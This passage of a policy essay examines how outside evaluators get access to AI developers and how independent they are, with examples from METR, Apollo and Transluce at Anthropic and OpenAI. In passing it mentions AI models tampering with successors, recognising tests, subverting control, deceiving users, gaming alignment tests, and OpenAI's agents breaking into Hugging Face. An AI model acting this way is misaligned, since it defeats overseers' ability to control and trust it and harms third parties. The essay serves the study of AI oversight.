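Their access–risk matrix rates the severity of each of these risks for six types of access, which range from ordinary queries to model internals, training data, evaluation data and the computers themselves. A developer can look up the access an evaluator has asked for, see which risks are most serious, and choose safeguards for those risks. The safeguards may be technical, procedural or contractual, and the paper assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

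The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements of how often anything goes wrong. They come from three workshops in late 2025 and from consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Both developers and evaluators took part, so the matrix is less likely to reflect only one side's interests, although Google supported the project. The matrix doesn't cover open models or testing by government regulators.

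Evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody saw sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

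The risk of a leak grows with the number of evaluators. If five organisations each had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. But what leaks matters more than how often leaks happen, and evaluators who work through an API or on the developer's machines have no copy of the weights to leak. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use, including accounts that expire, access limited to what a task needs, and logs of everything an evaluator opens. These measures take some of the developer's staff time, but that hardly justifies limiting every evaluator to queries.

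### Moving into the building

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough, even with better access. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Finally, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo points out that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happened much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders would normally have tested the model.

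Apollo proposes embedding an evaluator with the same access as the developer's own testers. If the internal testers got a new tool for reading activations, the evaluator would get it too, without anyone having to revise a list. But if the internal testers couldn't search the training data, the evaluator couldn't either. A fixed minimum, like Charnock and colleagues' levels, would help in that case, so the two approaches work best together.

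In September 2026, embedding evaluators in AI companies went from a proposal to a commitment within days. Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged on September 12 to do the same. Several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The deadline for hiring them is December 31, 2026. It is easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by then, but much harder to tell whether the auditor has enough access to be useful.

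### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. METR publishes its own risk assessments.

The terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic didn't redact anything, and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they saw only the company's internal risk report, so they had little means of checking it.

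Two publications from November 5 show what more access can do. One is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But they disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, which they found it plausible the models had already crossed. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's goodwill might not have published that disagreement. Publishing it is better evidence of independence than a policy document, though one case doesn't prove independence.

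The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

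Anthropic's other large partner is the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for such work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

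### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give enough detail to compare their terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
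| Team and time | Six people, announced in October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models subvert attempts to align or control them | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, copies saved during training, relevant data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
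| Possible redactions | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What it can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affected its conclusions | What access it requested and what OpenAI refused |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The restriction protects OpenAI from employees' careless remarks, but an employee's warning may also stay private when no document supports it.

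METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training that rewards a model for its actions. METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI also plan an assessment of the systems that monitor models.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. In January, Charnock and colleagues had found no outsider doing this kind of white-box work on a closed model. But the analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may be valuable safety research, but it gives the public a weaker check than an assessment written for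 outsiders.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends it devices and a workspace. METR doesn't accept payment for this kind of work either.

Critics object that Altman had promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pledge of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Mowshowitz also thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House accord, and welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily.

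The critics are right that outside evaluators have less access than employees. Suppose a Transluce evaluator reads a transcript in which a model refers to something it learned in another training run. An employee with the right permissions could open the records of that run the same afternoon. The evaluator has to ask OpenAI for them, which reveals what the evaluator suspects, and OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can appeal disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

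A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its users, the committee would read about it in the unredacted report, but the public would not. Apollo thinks that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use.

OpenAI can answer that this is a first phase. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication that didn't exist a few months earlier, and OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. The pilot's six weeks include up to 30 business days, more than the code's 20. Its access is hard to place on Charnock and colleagues' scale. The past transcripts resemble the information in AL3, but Transluce's announced access to the models looks closer to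 AL1, apart from any tools OpenAI approves later.

Anthropic gave METR broader access and then redacted most of the best evidence. A public comparison of such schemes therefore needs to rate what the evaluators saw separately from what they could publish.

### Who counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum terms for evaluators' work in a standard called AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends that evaluators get relevant information about training, the developer's existing test results and known weaknesses, and be able to fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report the conditions it worked under.

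In September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that AI developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators should keep full editorial control. By that standard, OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models is a problem even if Transluce writes its entire report. Accenture, which helps companies and governments deploy AI, fails the letter's test if it earns significant sums from doing that with Anthropic.

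Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 would let badly compromised evaluators through. In the essay's hypothetical example, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation group funded by their father's charity. The father may have invested in the company, and during the evaluation the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, that it is lenient about family ties, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

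Better rules could close most of those gaps. They could require evaluators to disclose their donors' investments and to bar staff from joining a company for a year after evaluating it. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods. But such rules leave fewer qualified people available to do the work.

Bak-Coleman's other objection, that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, is harder to meet. A standard that binds evaluators can't change that incentive, because the developer controls the invitations. Refusing payment doesn't help much either if the evaluator still needs access. A contract lasting several years would weaken the pressure, and so would a law that took away the developer's choice of evaluator, which the voluntary schemes leave in place.

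### Skill and repeatable tests

Access is of little use to evaluators who don't know what to look for. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so it has an interest in how people define the job, but METR's experience supports her point. METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and still couldn't measure its abilities reliably.

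Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. A financial auditor can check accounts against settled rules, but AI developers don't make structured claims about safety that someone could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

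If that is right, a certificate from an embedded evaluator would offer more assurance than is justified. Evaluators would be more useful if they published their evidence, so that other researchers could debate it and improve the methods. Heavy redaction therefore reduces what the field learns from each assessment, even when every redaction has a good reason.

Embedded evaluations are difficult to repeat because outsiders can't rerun a test on a model they can't query, and a developer may retire the model soon afterwards. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the same model after newer ones replace it. A developer could also let two evaluators examine the same question separately. If each had an independent 30% chance of missing a fault, both would miss it 9% of the time. But evaluators who use the same methods will tend to miss the same faults, which is a reason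 to choose groups with different expertise. The open letter recommends that developers do this and let evaluators explain where their conclusions differ.

### Does the duty move with the access?

METR's six people at Anthropic agreed to assess particular risks, and there are far fewer of them than Anthropic staff. Nobody proposes that they share the duty to run every check their access allows, though they now would if duties simply followed access.

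Giving outside evaluators access also doesn't reduce the developer's duties. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility" and that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability. This is a company's description of its own position, not a legal ruling, but there is good reason to hold Anthropic to it. If Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests fails to detect deception, only OpenAI can repair the test, retrain the model or postpone a release. A developer that could pass its duty to an evaluator would also have a reason to choose the least demanding one it could find.

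Evaluators who accept access take on duties of their own. They must do the agreed work competently, protect what they learn, and tell readers what they could not examine. Their ability to do the last depends on the contract, so the rights to disclose redactions and refusals are important. Without those rights, an evaluator could publish a report that is accurate in every sentence but misleadingly favorable because it omits what the evaluator could not examine.

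It is less clear whether evaluators should be liable for their mistakes. A nonprofit that was liable for every harm it failed to predict would probably stop evaluating models, and the developer is the one who decides to release the model. But an evaluator that faces no penalty for mistakes may become careless, especially if the developer hosting it prefers favorable results. A narrower rule could make evaluators liable only for negligent or misleading reports, while the developer remains responsible for the model.
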